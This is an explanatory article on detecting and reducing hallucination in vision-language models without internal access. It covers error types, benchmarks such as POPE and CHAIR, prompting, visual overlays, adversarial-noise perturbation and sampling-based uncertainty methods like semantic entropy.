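# Reducing hallucination in vision-language models without access to their weights or attention maps

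## What counts as a hallucination, and what can a user do without internal access?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are VLMs, and people use them to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about scanned documents. A VLM hallucinates when its answer contains a statement that the image contradicts or does not support. The problem predates chat assistants. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested several captioning systems and found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions named an object that was not in the picture.

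Most people use a VLM through a website or an API that returns only text, so they cannot inspect or change the computation behind an answer. Their options for dealing with a hallucination depend on the type of error, its source and how much the service lets them see.

### One photograph, four kinds of error

Take a photograph of a brown dog lying under a dining table. Two cups and a bowl stand on the table, and there is no chair anywhere in the frame. An answer about this picture can go wrong in at least four ways:

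- existence: "There is a chair next to the table."
- attribute: "The dog is black."
- count: "There are three cups on the table."
- relation: "The dog is lying on the table."

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses slightly different categories, treating number as basic information about an object, alongside its type and location. Counting deserves its own entry because it is harder to check. Seeing one cup is enough to confirm that a cup is present, but confirming the number of cups requires finding all of them. The survey also counts contradictions of general knowledge as hallucinations, such as when a model mistakes the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. Rechecking the image does little to correct such an error, since the model may have identified the building's shape correctly.

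"The dog is waiting for its owner" is a borderline case, but it counts as a hallucination because nothing in the photograph supports it, even though nothing contradicts it. Failing to mention the bowl is also borderline, but it doesn't count because an omission makes no false statement. A method that works by deleting claims can therefore eliminate hallucinations by reducing a caption to "a table", which is nearly useless.

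Much of the research covers only existence errors. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, chose these errors because they offer the clearest ground truth, since an object is either in the picture or not. That is sensible, but evidence that a method removes nonexistent objects from a description doesn't show that it also corrects wrong colours or counts.

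### How a VLM turns an image into an answer

Guo, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models*, divide a typical VLM into three modules. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches, adds information about where each patch sits, and turns the patches into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A connector then translates these vectors into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model receives the result as a row of visual tokens, next to the tokens of the user's question. (A token is the unit in which the model handles text, usually a word or a piece of one.)

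The language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(next token | image, prompt, tokens already written)

The model then selects one token, either the most probable one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the answer and repeats the computation. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable token. The model cannot change a token it has already written, and once it has written "chair", every later word depends on that word.

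Suppose the answer reads "a brown dog under a table next to a chair", but the image has no chair. One possible cause is misperception, where the encoder turns something else, such as a table leg and its shadow, into vectors that resemble those of a chair. Another is what researchers call a language prior, the model's tendency to write what usually goes together in text, whatever the image shows. In that case, the encoder may have worked correctly, but the model produced "chair" because the word so often follows "table next to a" in the training text. The user sees the same sentence in both cases.

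Guo and colleagues list further sources of error. The connector may translate poorly between visual and textual representations, the training data may contain other models' hallucinations, and random sampling can pick a poor token. A sampling error should disappear when the user asks again, but a strong language prior will probably produce the same hallucinated chair.

### How much of the blame falls on the language prior?

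Rohrbach and colleagues devised a way to separate the two main causes, at least on average. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. They then checked which model agreed with the captioning system's mistakes. One caption read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", but the picture had no fork. The language-only model ranked "fork" among its top predictions, while the image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. Among several versions of one captioning system, those that hallucinated more made errors more like the language-only model's.

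Those systems were far smaller than current VLMs, but later work on VLMs found a similar pattern. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested four VLMs on COCO, a widely used set of labelled everyday photographs. Between 42% and 55% of the objects the models invented were among the ten most frequent objects in COCO. In pictures that contained a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often accompany one. These results fit a language prior well but don't prove one, since a vision encoder trained on similar photographs could have learned the same associations.

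Chen and colleagues at Princeton used a more direct test. They fed finished captions back into the model with a blank grey image and checked whether the model still predicted the false object at the same point in the text. If it did, they classed the hallucination as language-based. If the prediction changed, the image had played some part, though the researchers acknowledge that the language prior may also have contributed. The test therefore isolates language-based errors fairly cleanly but doesn't separate the causes of the rest.

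False objects also tend to come late in an answer. In the 2018 captions, which averaged nine words, the hallucinated object was on average the sixth word. Each word may strengthen the language prior's influence on the next, and there is some support for this. When Rohrbach and colleagues blocked the false word, the rest of the sentence changed 47.3% of the time. In the Princeton experiments, researchers prompted models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, and with LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model, hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the caption. They suggest that models ordinarily leave small objects until the end and that small objects are harder to recognise. If so, late errors may be due as much to poor visibility as to the influence of earlier words.

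### Three levels of access

Researchers sort methods by what the user can read and change. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training. Hidden states are the vectors it computes between input and output, and attention maps record how strongly each token draws on the others.

| Access | What the user can read | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The text of the answer | The image, the prompt and the number of requests |
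| Grey-box | The text, plus probabilities for some or all output tokens | The same as with black-box access |
| White-box | All of the above, plus weights, hidden states and attention maps | All of the above, including the computation while the model writes |

With white-box access, a user can steer a model without retraining it by changing its hidden states or attention while it writes. This requires a copy of the model that the user can run and whose internals they can access. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, therefore describes white-box detectors as better suited to open-source models than to systems available only through an API.

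Grey-box access adds less than white-box access but is still useful. Suppose the model assigned "dog" a probability of 0.98 and "chair" a probability of 0.35 when it wrote each word. A common uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.02 for "dog" and 1.05 for "chair". Another is entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over all the candidate tokens. If a service returns only the top few candidates, a user can calculate the first score for any token on the list but can only approximate entropy.

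On grey-box access, *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) describes token probabilities as commonly available through commercial APIs. This is a general remark about language-model services, so it doesn't establish whether a given provider returns probabilities for a given model, for how many candidates, or for requests that include an image. Providers can also change access to probabilities, temperature and other sampling controls from one model to the next. Text is the only output users can count on everywhere, so anyone who plans to rely on these other features should check the current documentation for the exact model.

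The literature uses these labels inconsistently, which can mislead readers. The Princeton study calls two of its detectors "black box", although both need the model's output logits, the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities. It found that these two detectors do much worse than white-box detectors on language-based hallucinations but about as well on hallucinations that depend on the image. The second result applies only to users with grey-box access, not to those whose service returns only text.

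### How researchers measure hallucination

Three benchmarks turn up again and again in this field. Two of them consist of yes-or-no questions, and the third scores free captions.

POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, comes from Li and colleagues. Each question has the form "Is there a dog in the image?", and half of the questions concern objects that are present. The benchmark's three splits differ in how they choose the absent objects:

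- The random split takes any absent object. For the photograph of the dog that might be a surfboard.
- The popular split takes objects that are frequent in the whole collection, such as a person or a car.
- The adversarial split takes objects that often appear together with what is in the picture, such as a chair or a fork. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes this split as the hardest, because it targets the model's reliance on language priors.

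The original POPE test used 500 images with six questions each, or 3,000 questions per split. A larger version covers three image collections and has 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). In *R-CoV*, Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026) used only 50 images per split, so a single question changes a split's accuracy by a third of a percentage point. POPE covers only object existence, though *H-POPE* (2024) adds questions about attributes.

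Besides accuracy, papers report precision and recall. On POPE, precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects present for which the model answers "yes". The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Li and colleagues' results show why one metric is not enough to measure hallucination. MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question in the popular and adversarial splits. That gave it a recall of 100%, a precision and an accuracy of 50%, and an F1 score of 66.67%, which looks respectable even though a model could get it without seeing the image. InstructBLIP, the best model in that comparison, had a recall of about 93% to 94% on all three splits, but its precision fell from 85.08% on the random split to 75.07% on the popular and 67.67% on the adversarial one. It recognised the objects present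 about equally well on each split, but answered "yes" more often about absent objects as precision fell.

The second benchmark is the existence subset of MME, a broader test suite by Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023). It has 30 images with two questions each, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with the correct answer "no". Accuracy is the share of the 60 questions that a model answers correctly. A stricter measure, accuracy+, is the share of the 30 images for which it answers both questions correctly. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy and 25% accuracy+, and a model that always answers "yes" scores zero on accuracy+. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with image input, reached 96.67% accuracy and 93.33% accuracy+, which means it got two questions wrong, each on a different image. With a test this small, good models differ by only one or two questions.

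For captions, most papers use CHAIR, which stands for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance and which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in the 2018 study. It consists of two measures, and lower values are better for both:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

A program finds the objects by matching words against a list of 80 COCO categories and their synonyms, so that "player", for instance, counts as a person. It then compares them with the image's object labels and with captions that people wrote for the same image. Both references are necessary, because people leave out objects that they find unremarkable, and the labels omit some objects that people would mention, such as a coffee table. Four possible captions for the photograph of the dog show how the calculation works:

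| Caption | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| A dog lies under a table. | dog, table | none |
| A dog lies under a table next to a chair. | dog, table, chair | chair |
| Two cups and a bowl stand on a table. | cup, bowl, table | none |
| A black dog sits on a table with three cups and a fork. | dog, table, cup, fork | fork |

The captions mention twelve objects, of which two are false, so CHAIR_I is 2/12, or about 0.17. Two of the four captions contain a false object, so CHAIR_S is 2/4, or 0.5. Papers often multiply these figures by 100. The last caption also misstates the dog's colour and position and the number of cups, but these errors don't affect either score.

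Detection methods need different measures because they score how doubtful each claim is instead of giving a yes or no. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with 0.5 as the chance level. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises how precise the detector's warnings remain as the user lowers the threshold to catch more hallucinations. Its chance level is the share of claims that are hallucinated. Precision and recall here measure how well the detector finds false claims, whereas on POPE they measure how well the model identifies objects that are present.

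The Princeton results give a sense of scale. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, 22.8% of the objects that the researchers evaluated were hallucinations, so an AUPRC of 0.228 amounted to guessing. Token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.736 and an AUPRC of 0.451. A detector that used nothing except how late a word came in the caption reached 0.832 and 0.509, about level with the white-box methods. Scores of this size therefore do not show that a detector uses the image at all. (A user with black-box access can count words too, though the advantage vanished when the prompt called for small objects first.)

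### What is left to an outside user

Someone who has only the text of the answer can still do five things about the chair that is not in the photograph:

1. Change the input. The user can crop or enlarge the area around the table, mark it, or word the prompt differently before the model writes anything.
2. Sample again. The user puts the same question several times and compares the answers. A chair that came from an unlucky draw should be missing from most of them.
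3. Re-query, which means asking new questions about the image to check claims in the earlier answer. "Is there a chair?" is the simplest version. In R-CoV, the method of Xie and colleagues, the model first has to give coordinates for the supposed chair and then describe that region, and a separate step checks whether the description mentions a chair.
4. Consult another tool, such as an object detector or a second VLM, whose mistakes may differ from those of the first.
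5. Delete the doubtful claim, or withhold the whole answer, which researchers call abstention. This is the only one of the five that needs no better answer to put in place of the bad one, and it costs the user a true statement whenever the doubt was misplaced.

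## Can a different prompt or a marked-up image prevent the error?

The invented chair is easiest to deal with before the model writes it. A user can add an instruction, reword the question, or mark, crop or add noise to the image. None of these changes requires access to the model's weights or attention maps, though one method below needs a large labelled training set and another needs about two dozen requests per answer.

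### Telling the model to mention only what it can see

The obvious first step is to tell the model to be careful. *Risk-aware Selective Prompting for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and Yu, 2026) tested this by instructing LLaVA-1.5-7B to check whether it could see the object, to answer "yes" only if the object was clearly visible, and not to guess. The paper compared POPE answers with and without this instruction, counting fixes (wrong answers that became right) and breaks (right answers that became wrong).

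| POPE split | Fixes | Breaks | Net gain | Change in share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88 | 89 | −1 | −6.4 points |
| Popular | 113 | 91 | +22 | −5.4 points |
| Adversarial | 198 | 92 | +106 | −8.8 points |

The instruction did not help on the random split, but on the adversarial split it produced 106 more correct answers out of 3,000, which justifies adding one paragraph to the prompt.

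Huang and colleagues stress that the number of breaks stays near 90 however hard the questions are. This is probably because the breaks are real objects that the model now denies, and the questions about present objects are much the same in all three splits. On the adversarial split, recall fell from 0.896 to 0.836, a loss of 90 of the 1,500 present objects, which almost exactly matches the number of breaks. The instruction seems to make the model say "no" more often whether or not the object is present, which helps only where the model was saying "yes" too often.

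With the instruction, the share of attention that went to the image fell in 29 of the model's 32 layers, while the instruction itself took up a large share in the early ones. This is only a correlation, and the supposedly neutral prompt that Huang and colleagues used for comparison also told the model to describe only what was visible. When a second model, InstructBLIP, was given the shorter instruction "Be careful," its F1 score fell from 0.887 to 0.874 on the random split and barely changed on the other two.

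Both models are old and small, and the result may not carry over to models with the opposite bias. In *Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering for Mitigating Object Hallucination*, Woo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on the adversarial split with no special instruction and measured 93.33% precision and 76.47% recall. On 3,000 questions, that is about 82 invented objects and 353 missed ones. An instruction to say "yes" less often would target the smaller group of errors and risk adding to the larger. It makes sense to try such an instruction on a few dozen pictures with known contents, and count both kinds of error, before adding it to every prompt.

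Huang and colleagues propose adding the instruction only when the model seems unsure. For LLaVA-1.5 they judge this from attention maps, which an outside user doesn't have. For InstructBLIP they use the probability of the first answer token, which a user with grey-box access may be able to see. The InstructBLIP version added the instruction to 10% to 14% of questions and raised F1 on the adversarial split from 0.818 to 0.826. The signals are weak, though. With LLaVA-1.5, selective prompting raised adversarial F1 only from 0.810 to 0.812, while choosing the questions perfectly would have raised it to 0.862.

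### Questions that assume the chair is there

When a picture has no chair, a model is much more likely to hallucinate one if asked "What colour is the chair?" than if asked "Is there a chair?" *When Prompts Override Vision* (Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called HalluScope to measure this difference. Each picture is paired with one object that is present, one that is absent and unrelated to the scene, and one that is absent but usually accompanies the things in it. For example, one picture shows a baseball player with a bat but no cap. The direct question is whether the image contains a baseball cap. The loaded question is what logo appears on the batter's cap, and the model gets credit only if it rejects the premise.

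LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered the direct question about the plausible absent object in 54.6% of cases and rejected the false premise in 6.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a newer open model, did so in 81.5% and 64.8% of cases, respectively. These figures come from the half of the benchmark that took its candidate objects from COCO labels. Across both halves, the five models tested had false-premise rejection rates from 5.4% to 64.8%.

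Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the errors come more from the text than from misperceiving the image, because the same models nearly always recognise objects that are present and usually rule out unrelated ones. But a surfboard in a dining room is easier to rule out than a chair that might be half hidden behind a table, so misperception could still explain some of the errors about plausible objects. I think the comparison between the direct and loaded questions is stronger evidence, because both concern the same object in the same image and only the wording changes.

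The practical advice is therefore to ask the model whether an object is present before asking anything else about it, including questions like "How many chairs are there?" and "Is the dog on or under the chair?" Khayatan and colleagues also retrained LLaVA-1.5 to reject false premises, which requires access to the weights. Its rejection rate rose from about 6% to about 85%, but its recognition of objects that were present fell from about 95% to 84%.

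### Shorter answers, and reasoning first

Long descriptions contain more false objects than short ones, partly because they mention more objects. Suppose each object a model mentions has a 4% chance of being false, independently of the rest. A caption with two objects then contains at least one false object 1 − 0.96² ≈ 8% of the time, and a description with ten objects does so 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34% of the time. CHAIR_S therefore rises with length even if the error rate per object is constant, while CHAIR_I would not change.

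Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Poison as Cure*, asked LLaVA-1.5 for captions of at most 30 characters and measured a CHAIR_I of 3.97% and a CHAIR_S of 6.6%. Woo and colleagues asked the same model to describe images in detail and measured 18.1% and 62.8%. The two experiments used different samples and settings, so the ratio is rough, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain a fourfold gap in the per-object rate, CHAIR_I. The extra objects in a long answer are wrong more often than the first few.

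In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that length itself does not cause the hallucinations. They tested three open models on 500 COCO images and recorded how far into each answer the false objects appeared. They then either cropped the picture to the central third of its area or put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for further details. Both changes made false objects appear earlier, and adding more sentences of description moved them earlier still.

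They attribute this to a model's tendency to produce coherent, complete descriptions. Because it avoids repeating itself, once it has mentioned everything it can recognise, it adds things that usually belong in such a scene. To provoke hallucinations, they let a model finish its description and then made it continue from the words "There is also". Repeatedly asking "What else can you see?" does much the same thing.

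Zheng and colleagues measured where errors fall within an answer but did not test an instruction to be brief, so their results only indirectly support asking for the three or four main objects instead of "everything in detail". Short answers also leave things out, such as the bowl on the table.

Rewording a request for a description is less promising. When Zheng and colleagues used five different prompts for each image, about 70% of all false mentions were of objects named in at least two of the five answers.

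Asking the model to reason before it answers could help or hurt. Listing each cup and its position might well improve a count. But later words depend on the written reasoning, so a first sentence that mentions "a dining table with chairs" makes the wrong answer more likely. The careful instruction in Huang and colleagues' POPE experiment told the model to verify "in your mind", and the answers were at most ten tokens long, so the experiment didn't test written reasoning.

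### Boxes, circles and a router to choose between them

A user can also mark up the image. Black-Box Visual Prompt Engineering (BBVPE), a method from Woo and colleagues, adds a visual cue to the objects in an image before the VLM processes it. The candidate cues include a bounding box, a circle, an arrow, a centre point, a crop, and "reverse blur", which keeps the object sharp and blurs its surroundings. The method can also leave the image unchanged.

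BBVPE gets the object locations from SAM 2, a separate segmentation model that outlines the objects in an image, and uses it only for coordinates. A box around the dog shows the VLM where an object is but does not identify it as a dog.

No single overlay works best for every image, so a small "router" model picks one. Woo and colleagues train it as follows:

1. They take a labelled COCO image and make a version of it with each overlay.
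2. They ask the VLM six questions about each version, three about present objects and three about absent ones.
3. They score each overlay by the share of correct answers and label the image with the winner. If two overlays tie for first place, they discard the image.
4. They train the router to predict the winner from the image alone. It consists of CLIP, an existing image encoder that they leave unchanged, and a small trainable network on top. It gives every overlay a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and learns to put a high probability on the winning label.

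For the photograph of the dog, the questions might be about a dog, a table, a cup, a chair, a fork and a surfboard. If the VLM answers four correctly with the plain image, five with the box and six with the reverse blur, the label is "reverse blur". The trained router needs no further test questions. It picks an overlay, SAM 2 supplies the positions, and the VLM answers once.

Preparing each training picture takes at least 42 answers from the VLM, because it has to answer six questions about the plain image and about each of the six overlays above. With only six questions, ties must also be common, which wastes many of those answers. The preparation has to be repeated for every model, because Woo and colleagues found that preferences for overlays did not transfer from one VLM to another.

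They tested two open models and two proprietary ones, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet (an Anthropic model, also from 2024):

| Model | POPE adversarial accuracy, plain → BBVPE | CHAIR_S, plain → BBVPE | CHAIR_I, plain → BBVPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.73 → 81.33 | 62.8 → 46.3 | 18.1 → 14.9 |
| InstructBLIP | 80.73 → 81.23 | 53.6 → 41.5 | 14.7 → 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.50 → 86.00 | 44.9 → 32.0 | 8.0 → 4.9 |
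| Claude 3 Sonnet | 77.13 → 78.00 | 38.5 → 31.7 | 12.1 → 10.7 |

The gains on POPE are small, between 0.5 and 1.8 points across all models and splits, and they do not always come from fewer hallucinations. For GPT-4o on the adversarial split, recall rose from 76.47% to 78.67% while precision fell from 93.33% to 92.19%. On 3,000 questions, that means the model recognised about 33 more real objects but also reported about 18 more that were absent, so accuracy rose even though hallucinations increased.

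The caption results are much stronger, and here the router helps. A randomly chosen overlay barely changed CHAIR_S, and the best single overlay for each model lowered it less than the router did (to 36.5 for GPT-4o, against 32.0 with the router). The best single overlay was a centre point for the two open models, reverse blur for GPT-4o and an arrow for Claude.

CHAIR can also improve because descriptions have become less detailed. Woo and colleagues partly checked for this with LLaVA-1.5 by asking GPT-4o to rate the descriptions on five criteria, including detail and completeness. The total rose from 35.24 to 36.38 with BBVPE, so the router doesn't appear to have improved CHAIR by leaving things out. Putting a centre point on every image, however, reduced hallucinations but lowered the total to 33.00. Using one overlay on every image may therefore produce fewer false objects but worse descriptions.

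Woo and colleagues also report an "oracle" that uses the best overlay for each image, chosen after the fact. It would cut GPT-4o's CHAIR_S to 8.4, which they see as room for better routers. Some of that reduction is surely luck, because keeping whichever of several descriptions has the fewest errors improves the score even if nothing in the image could have predicted which description that would be.

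A router trained on COCO also helped on GQA, where it raised LLaVA-1.5's adversarial accuracy from 69.07% to 70.30%, compared with 71.73% for a router trained on GQA itself. Woo and colleagues note that they tested only object hallucination in natural photographs, not documents or diagrams, that the router ignores the user's question, and that its training was sometimes unstable.

### Adding noise that a person can barely see

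Zhang and colleagues' method, visual adversarial perturbation (VAP), adds slight noise to the image instead of drawing marks on it. Attackers use such noise to make models fail, but VAP searches for noise that makes them rely more on the image. Although the paper's formulas use gradients, which normally require white-box access, VAP estimates them from the model's answers. It needs repeated requests to the model and a text encoder that the user runs separately.

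The idea is that an answer should agree with what the model writes about the picture unprompted, and should differ from what it writes when it can hardly see the picture. If a heavily distorted copy yields the same text as the original, the text probably comes from the language prior. VAP therefore collects three texts: A, the answer to the user's question; B, what the model writes about the image with an empty prompt; and C, what it writes about a distorted copy with an empty prompt. CLIP's text encoder turns each text into a vector, and the similarities between the vectors give a score. In simplified notation:

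L = w₁·sim(A, B) − w₂·sim(A, C) − w₃·sim(B, C)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ differ from model to model. VAP then adds ten random noise patterns to the original image, one at a time, obtains new versions of A and B for each, and sees how the score changes:

δ = (1 / Nβ) · Σ [L(x + βγₙ) − L(x)] · γₙ

Here x is the image, γₙ is the nth noise pattern, β is its strength and N is 10. VAP combines the patterns into a single direction δ, counting those that raise the score as positive and those that lower it as negative. It then shifts the image slightly in that direction and asks the question again. The whole process takes 24 requests, with 3 at the start, 20 for the noise patterns and 1 for the final answer.

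VAP can use a smaller model in place of the target while it searches for the noise. Noise made with the 1-billion-parameter version of Intern-VL2 raised the 8-billion version's accuracy from 82.00% to 84.07%. Noise made with the 8-billion version itself raised it to 84.81%, but took about eight times as much computation. This proxy is optional. It came from the same family as the target, and users of a proprietary model rarely have a smaller model from its family to run.

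VAP improved POPE accuracy for all eight open models that Zhang and colleagues tested. On the adversarial split, the gains ranged from 0.59 points for LLaVA-OneVision to 2.81 points for Intern-VL2. Random noise of the same strength did worse than VAP on every model, so the direction of the noise matters. On short captions the effect was tiny. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S fell from 6.6% to 6.5%, a difference of one caption in 1,000 images. The paper gives no error bars.

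VAP is black-box in principle, but Zhang and colleagues tested no proprietary model, so it may not work through a commercial API. The service may resize or compress the image and destroy the noise. If it samples its answers at random, the score will change between requests for reasons unrelated to the noise. The method also has little to measure when a model answers only "Yes", a problem Zhang and colleagues noticed with LLaVA-OneVision. I wouldn't start with VAP, because it takes 24 times as many requests and improves POPE scores by only a point or two.

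### Cropping and zooming

It is easier to see why cropping might work. LLaVA-1.5 turns every image into 576 visual tokens, so a cup that covers 1/576 of the photograph gets about one token. If the user crops the photograph to a ninth of its area around the cup, the cup gets about nine. This should help when the model fails because the object is too small, provided that the original file contains the detail. It can't help when the model identifies the table leg correctly but still writes "chair" because chairs often appear with tables.

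Cropping also removes evidence, since the rest of the room may show that a dark vertical shape is a table leg. *The Role of Background Information in Reducing Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2025) examined an automatic method of highlighting parts of an image and concluded that preserving the background is crucial for reducing object hallucination. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, cropping made false objects appear earlier in descriptions. Woo and colleagues, however, found that cropping was the best single overlay for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet on POPE, although it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than a point on each split and slightly lowered Claude's on the adversarial split.

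These results are compatible if the effect of cropping depends on the task. A close crop works well for a specific question about a small thing in a known place, such as the number on a door. It works poorly for a general description, because the model has less to describe but still tends to write as much. If a service accepts several images, the user can send both the whole photograph and the enlarged detail.

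Some commercial models, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini (released in April 2025), can use tools to crop, enlarge and rotate an image while they reason. The user doesn't have to know where to look, but the model may choose the wrong region. When asked about a chair that isn't there, it may zoom in on a table leg and report a chair. Better scores on small print or detailed diagrams would not rule out this error. A more useful test is to run the same model with the tools on and off, ask about plausible objects that are absent, and count invented and missed objects separately.

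## What does disagreement between repeated answers reveal?

A user can also send the same image and prompt several times. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "bus" when it names the vehicle in a photograph, it will write "bus" nearly every time. If it divides the probability between "bus" and "truck", random sampling will produce "bus" in some answers and "truck" in others. Repeated answers therefore give the user a rough estimate of probabilities that the service doesn't show.

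Each request should start a new conversation, because otherwise the model's answer would depend on its earlier ones. The service also has to sample at random. At a temperature of 0, the model always selects the most probable token, so ten identical answers don't show that it is certain.

### Taking a vote

The simplest way to use repeated answers is majority voting, which keeps the most frequent one. Researchers have used it with text models on reasoning problems, where the model works through each problem several times and only its final answers count as votes.

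Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about one photograph correctly 70% of the time. The majority of five answers is then correct about 84% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy. With more samples, the majority is more likely to match the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is true.

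Majority voting returns the same answer whether the vote is six to four or ten to zero, although the closer vote should worry the user more. It also requires answers that are easy to match, which rules out paragraph-length descriptions.

### Checking each sentence against other samples

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), a method for text models, was an early way around both problems. It starts from one main answer, draws further answers to the same prompt, and checks every sentence of the main answer against each of them. The paper tests five ways of comparing them, from counting words to asking a language model. In the best version, a language model reads one sampled answer at a time and decides whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over all samples. A sentence that gets 2 "yes" and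 18 "no" answers from 20 samples scores 0.9.

GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly biographies, and people labelled all 1,908 sentences. The main answer used a temperature of 0, and the 20 samples used a temperature of 1. Because 73% of the sentences contained false information, guessing would give an AUPRC of 73.0. SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4, while the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 87.5. SelfCheckGPT therefore beat a grey-box method using only text output, but it required 20 extra answers and a separate comparison for each pair of sentence and sample.

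The method did nearly as well with 4 samples as with 20. The correlation between its scores and human ratings of whole passages was 76.5 with 4 samples and 78.3 with 20. Agreement among samples is a weaker check than an independent source, especially when a passage mixes true and invented content. Checking against a real Wikipedia paragraph instead of the samples improved results only a little on the main test. On the harder task of finding seriously false sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, it raised AUPRC from 53.2 to 65.3.

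### Counting meanings instead of words

"It's a bus", "A bus" and "The vehicle is a bus" are three different strings with one meaning. A measure that treats them as three answers will report disagreement where there is none. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A language model makes that judgement. The score is the entropy over the groups:

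H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of a group, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a user asks ten times what vehicle is in a photograph and gets "bus" six times, "truck" or "lorry" three times and "van" once. There are three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The result is in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. If two of the answers had been "truck" and one had been "lorry", and the grouping step had put the two words in separate groups, the result would have been 1.09 even though the meanings of the answers had not changed.

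Grouping can also split answers that don't conflict. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers about a launch date named the day and others only the year, and the method wrongly reported uncertainty. Similarly, when describing a picture, "a red double-decker bus" and "a bus" can end up in separate groups because only the first implies the second. Asking for a one-word answer avoids most such cases.

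The original version of semantic entropy calculates p from token probabilities, adding up the probabilities of all the sampled answers in a group, so it requires grey-box access. The version in the bus example, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete, uses the share of answers in each group as p and needs only text. They found that the two perform about equally well.

The main experiments covered text models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over the exact wording, without grouping. The method is meant to detect wrong answers that change with the random draw. It cannot catch an error that the model makes every time, because the entropy is then 0.

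*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where all samples fall into a single group. One of its methods passes these cases to a trained classifier that uses token probabilities, since a model may give the same answer ten times while assigning only a middling probability to the decisive word. The benchmarks are mostly text but include reading handwritten cheques from images. A user without access to token probabilities cannot use this classifier.

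Those who do have them may not need many samples. *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) compares semantic entropy with token-level uncertainty scores on questions about images. It reports that semantic entropy has only a slightly higher AUROC on certain datasets and requires much more computation.

### Blurring the image and rewording the question

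Repeating the same question about the same image shows only how much random sampling changes the answer. VL-Uncertainty also changes the input in ways that should not affect the correct answer. If the model answers "bus" for the original image but "truck" after a slight blur, the first answer probably rested on weak evidence.

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, proceed as follows:

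1. The VLM answers the original question at a temperature of 0.1. This is the answer under test.
2. A program makes five copies of the image, each blurrier than the last, and a small language model rewrites the question five times, with increasing freedom.
3. The VLM answers five pairs, with the mildest blur next to the mildest rewording and so on, at a higher temperature.
4. The small language model groups the five answers by meaning, and a program computes their entropy.
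5. If the entropy is above 1, the method labels the original answer a hallucination.

The check works with only the text of six answers from the VLM, provided the user can run or rent a small language model to do the rewording and grouping.

With an entropy threshold of 1, the method can never flag a yes-or-no answer. Using natural logarithms, five answers exceed that threshold only if they fall into at least three groups, none containing more than two answers. Answers to "Is there a chair?" form at most two groups, so their entropy cannot exceed 0.69. A user with POPE-like questions would therefore need a lower threshold.

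VL-Uncertainty beat plain semantic entropy in all 40 combinations of ten open models, from the LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 families, and four benchmarks. MM-Vet and LLaVA-Bench use free-form answers, and MMMU and ScienceQA are multiple-choice. The gain varied widely. On MM-Vet it ranged from 0.9 to 11 percentage points, and with InternVL2-8B on MMMU it was 0.24 points.

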